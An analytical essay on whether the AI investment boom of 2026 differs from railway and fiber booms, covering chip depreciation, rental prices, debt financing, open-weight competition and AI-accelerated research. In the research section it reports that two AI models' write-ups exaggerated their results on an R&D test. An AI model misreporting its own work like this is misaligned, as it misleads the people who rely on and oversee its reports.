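Backers of AI give several reasons to expect it to do better than earlier technologies. The strongest at the end of 2026 is that customers are renting most of the available computing capacity, while much of the fiber laid around 2000 never carried any traffic. In 2025 backers could also say that profitable companies were paying for the boom out of their own earnings, but the largest of them will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. AI investors are at a disadvantage because chips have to earn back their cost within years, whereas railway track had decades to do so. AI may also speed up the research that improves AI, which has little precedent, but the evidence is mixed.

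### Recovering the cost in five years or thirty

Suppose investors put $1 trillion into an asset and want a return of 10 percent a year. If the asset earns the same amount every year and is worthless at the end of its life, the annuity formula gives the cash they need after running costs:

cash per year = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the yearly return and n is the asset's life in years. For a five-year life, the result is $1 trillion × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 1.1^(−5)), or $264 billion a year.

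| Life of the asset | Cash needed per year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion |
| 5 years | $264 billion |
| 6 years | $230 billion |
| 30 years | $106 billion |

An asset that lasts five years has to earn two and a half times as much each year as one that lasts 30. Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that railway track laid in the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s.

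Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI campus, and buildings and power supply for the rest. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings and power supply 30, a $1 trillion investment needs to return about $211 billion a year (⅔ × $264 billion + ⅓ × $106 billion).

The formula also assumes that an old chip earns as much as a new one. If the cash from a five-year asset instead falls by 20 percent every year, the asset has to bring in $377 billion in the first year, and slow early sales are much harder to make up for later.

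### The dispute over chip lifetimes

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year on the books if the company expects to use it for four years and $5,000 if it expects to use it for eight. The longer estimate raises reported profit even though the chip is the same.

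*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the big technology companies used to assume that servers lasted three or four years and now assume five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI was advancing quickly. In the same reporting season, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

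Cooper does not find the companies' estimates unreasonable. Two companies can plan to replace the same chip at different times, and a company that assumes too long a life eventually has to report the loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

Chips rarely wear out. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that cloud companies retired three older Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch, though the chips still worked. Operators of one research cluster replaced fewer than 1 percent of their AI chips a year. A widely quoted failure rate of 9 percent comes from interruptions to a training run at Meta, most of which didn't require a new chip.

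The more serious argument is that a working chip can stop being worth its cost. Nvidia now releases new chips every year, and each generation does much more computing with the same electricity. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026) calculated from rental prices that a chip stops covering its full cost in its fourth year. Rents for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, fell from nearly $8 an hour in 2024 to less than $3 in late 2025, and to less than $1 on the open market in early 2026.

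Rents then rose, and by early September the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22 percent more than a month before (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). In October one index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, so even the current price is uncertain (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

Brightman assumes that customers rent a chip for 60 percent of the hours in a year. At $2.74 an hour, it would then bring in

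2.74 × 8,760 × 0.6 ≈ $14,400 a year

Recovering $40,000 over five years at 10 percent takes about $10,600 a year. Annual revenue of about $14,400 would leave $3,800 for electricity and other running costs, but at $1 an hour the chip brings in only about $5,300 a year. Whether the chip is a reasonable investment or a terrible one therefore depends on the rent it earns in its later years.

Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that every tracked chip rented for more in October 2026 than in January. Rents were 9 to 143 percent above a line that falls steadily to zero over six years, but rents for the two older models had been below that line for longer than above it. Andreessen Horowitz also profits when people believe in AI. Rajgopal adds that rent is a flow of income, so it doesn't directly show what a buyer would pay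 for the chip.

Six years looks like a fair estimate of a chip's useful life at late-2026 rents, but those rents reflect a shortage of newer chips. In a glut, customers could rent newer chips cheaply and would have little use for older ones. Even nine years is far less than the life of a railway, so asset life is a disadvantage for AI investors whichever estimate is right.

The short life of AI chips is probably a disadvantage for productivity too, because a crash would leave less behind. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, expects two-year-old chips to be nearly worthless to new companies after a crash. That seems too pessimistic. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, can run one open model for $0.12 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), compared with $0.27 for the H100.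 The two figures come from different setups, but they suggest that old chips can still do useful work. The buildings and power connections would last much longer than the chips.

The short lives of chips also make the boom look larger than it is. Brightman estimates that if chips earn most of their return in three years, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion in spending projected for 2026 would add to the stock of capital. The rest would replace equipment that has lost its value.

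### Capacity in use

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, says companies laid dark fiber on speculation, while nearly every AI chip now has a buyer before it is made (董, in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来*). His firm had just launched an AI infrastructure fund. Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, similarly found that customers rented 90 percent of available A100 capacity in September 2026, up from 74 percent in March, even though suppliers had added 13 percent more capacity. In the dot-com era, traffic filled perhaps 5 to 15 percent of the backbone capacity that was ready for use.

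Prices are better evidence of a shortage than occupancy. Telecom executives also spoke of a shortage in 2000, when circuit prices were already falling fast. But rents for AI chips have been rising, which is hard to explain without a real shortage.

Chip rentals don't prove that end users are paying for AI, because a developer can rent chips with investors' money, just as telecom companies once bought capacity from one another. A shortage can also end quickly if more efficient chips and software multiply capacity, as better equipment did for fiber networks.

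Ben Horowitz, the firm's cofounder, told the same interviewer that demand for tokens might grow by nearly 1,000 percent a year, or elevenfold. That is close to the rate in the 100-day claim about internet traffic. PyTorchKR's *a16z State of Markets II* (2026) reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models, rose about 27-fold in a year. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and a single service can grow by gaining market share, as AT&T's internet network did in 2000.

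Spending on AI also grows more slowly than use when prices fall. From October to November 2026, paid token use rose 79 percent and the average price fell 39 percent, so spending rose only 8 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If spending kept growing by 8 percent a month, it would still rise about 150 percent in a year, more than the 69 percent a year that the planned data centers need. However, spending had grown 40 percent the month before, so neither month is a reliable guide to the next year.

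On the whole, high use favors investors while the shortage lasts. It shows less about productivity, because people can use a tool heavily before it changes how much their company produces.

### Speed of adoption

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, by OpenAI's count, less than three years after its release. The internet took about ten years to reach a billion users after the public began using it in 1995. AI spread faster partly because people already had the phones, computers and internet connections they needed to use it. A factory owner who wanted electric power, by contrast, had to buy motors and wait for a power line.

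Easy access brings in revenue sooner, which helps investors in short-lived chips. But it shortens only the first part of the delay before productivity rises, because companies still have to reorganize, as factories did to use electric power. According to PyTorchKR, Andreessen Horowitz's own slides describe adoption as broad but shallow, since 69 percent of S&P 500 companies have deployed AI but only 2 percent publish a measure of it that they track over time. Companies may measure more than they publish, but investors can't use unpublished measures to judge the benefits.

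### From profits to borrowing

Hoffman (2025) wrote in *The AI spending boom doesn’t (entirely) deserve comparisons to past frenzies* that the AI boom in September 2025 was "being funded, not financed." Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were mostly spending profits from advertising, software and cloud computing, whereas railroad and telecom companies had borrowed heavily. A company that wastes its own profits hurts its shareholders, but one that can't repay its loans also hurts its lenders and whoever lent to them. Hoffman also pointed out that leases kept some of the cost of the AI boom out of the spending figures.

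The difference has since become much smaller. The Bank of England expects AI-related bond issues by the hyperscalers to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is almost two-fifths of the roughly $800 billion the five largest companies plan to spend, though not all of the borrowed money has to fund this year's projects. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now total more than $4 trillion.

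Meta's Hyperion data center shows how a company can take on such a commitment. By Van Nieuwerburgh's account, Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost. Meta will rent the site for four years from 2029 and can renew the lease four times, until 2049. If it leaves early, the owners will sell the site, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. Accounting rules allow Meta to leave both the rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now. The arrangement will cost over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary bonds would have.

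Hyperion's lenders are probably not relying on the chips. The project costs about $15 million per megawatt, which is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power alone. AI equipment would add about $40 million per megawatt. The lenders' main risk is that nobody will want such a large site in the 2040s. By March 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's had counted $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, including $660 billion that was not on their balance sheets.

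Suppliers also finance their customers, as telecom equipment makers such as Lucent did in the 1990s. If a chipmaker owns part of an AI developer that then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which made trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth.

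The remaining difference still favors investors in the largest companies. These companies have other profitable businesses, which most telecom start-ups lacked, so they are more likely to survive a fall in demand. AI developers and independent data center companies have less protection. Financing does not directly raise productivity, but a credit crisis could halt useful construction, as the failure of Jay Cooke's bank did in 1873. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that big buildouts often end with too much debt and some failed projects, even when the investments are productive.

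### Who keeps the gains

American railroads kept about 7 percent of the social return on their construction. Kshirsagar thinks the owners of AI infrastructure could keep much more, for three reasons. Railroads charged by weight and distance, and regulators eventually limited their rates, while no regulator limits what an AI company charges per token. A railroad couldn't see which farms were most profitable, but a cloud company can see which of its customers' AI products are growing. And railroads had trouble entering farming, while Microsoft and Google already sell software that competes with their customers' products.

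If Kshirsagar is right, investors could do better with AI than they did with railways and users could do worse, even if the productivity gain were the same size, because more of it would go to shareholders.

The railway comparison supports the argument about regulation less well than it first appears to. By Kshirsagar's own account, regulators did not effectively limit the railroads until nearly two decades after the 1887 law. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 7 percent estimate is for 1890, so most of the gain was already going to others before the limits took effect. Competition between railroads and the spread of benefits through other industries probably mattered more than regulation.

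Competition among AI companies is strong too, largely because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kshirsagar calls them the main counterargument. Ornn compared 11 open-weight models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Several popular open models were each available from 18 to 22 providers. However, closed models were cheaper at some levels of ability, and the best closed model was better than any open one.

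Open models limit what a closed model's owner can charge:

highest price for the closed model = price of the open model + value of the better result

If an open model does a task for $1 and a closed model's answer is worth 50 cents more to the customer, the closed model's owner can charge at most $1.50, even if the task saves the customer $100. The owner can charge far more for tasks that no open model can do. How much of the value the owners keep therefore depends on how long their best models stay ahead and how much it costs customers to switch.

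The fall in token prices in November suggests that competition is pushing prices down so far. Brightman argues that AI customers pay less than the full cost of the computing they use, because each large company would rather lose money than fall behind. That helps users now, but a few surviving companies could raise prices later. Investors as a group faced a similar arms race during the fiber boom.

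### AI that speeds up research

Earlier technologies also helped researchers. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and cheap sequencing made finding genes much faster. But people still had to come up with most of the ideas. If AI could do that too, each generation of AI could help build the next one sooner.

Whether progress would then accelerate depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI makes research twice as fast, and one generation takes 12 months to develop. If each generation is 1.5 times as hard to develop as the last, the next takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the one after that takes less than seven. If each is three times as hard, the next two take 18 months and 27 months.

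*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) gives the strongest evidence for acceleration. It measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR estimates that the length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

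Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour result comes from tasks with answers that a grader can check. Inventing a good research idea is a different kind of task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could develop a training method as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups exaggerated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent one.

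This single task shows that completing long software tasks is a different skill from improving AI. It can't show that models are unable to invent training methods in general, and better models keep being released.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI helps it build better AI. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment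 for faster Gemini releases*).

The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while an executive has an interest in describing progress as rapid. The two accounts could both be true if AI's contribution grew in the meantime, or if it helped with each new model without changing the overall pace. Writing code is only part of research. If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only

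1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

Research outside AI has slow steps too. If AI cut the average time from a genetic discovery to a drug's first human trial from 13 years to one, approval would still take another eight years.

Faster research could raise productivity more than any of the other differences. It might not help the investors paying for today's data centers, since faster progress would also make their chips and models obsolete sooner.

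### Differences that people could have named in advance

People also called earlier technologies exceptional, and they were sometimes right about the facts. In 1998 the U.S. Commerce Department correctly reported that people were adopting the internet faster than they had adopted electricity, but telecom investors still lost money.

Any two technologies differ in many ways, so a supporter who already knows how AI is doing can always find differences that favor it. A difference deserves more weight if someone could have named it before seeing the results and if it is clear what evidence would count against it.

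| Claimed difference | When someone could have named it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips have short lives | Before the boom, from companies' accounts | Chips still earning a full return after ten years |
| Customers use the capacity | Only once data centers were running | Rents falling as new capacity opens |
| People adopt AI quickly | Before the boom, since they already had phones and computers | Many users who stop paying after a trial |
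| Profits pay for the boom | By September 2025 | Heavy borrowing, as in 2026 |
| Owners keep more of the gains | During the boom, from their control of both models and computing | Prices that keep falling toward cost |
| AI speeds up AI research | In 1965 | Steady progress even after AI does most of the research |

The date in the last row comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion." Because the idea came decades before the spending of 2026, it is a more credible exception than one investors thought of after buying the shares. Good also thought that people would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century.
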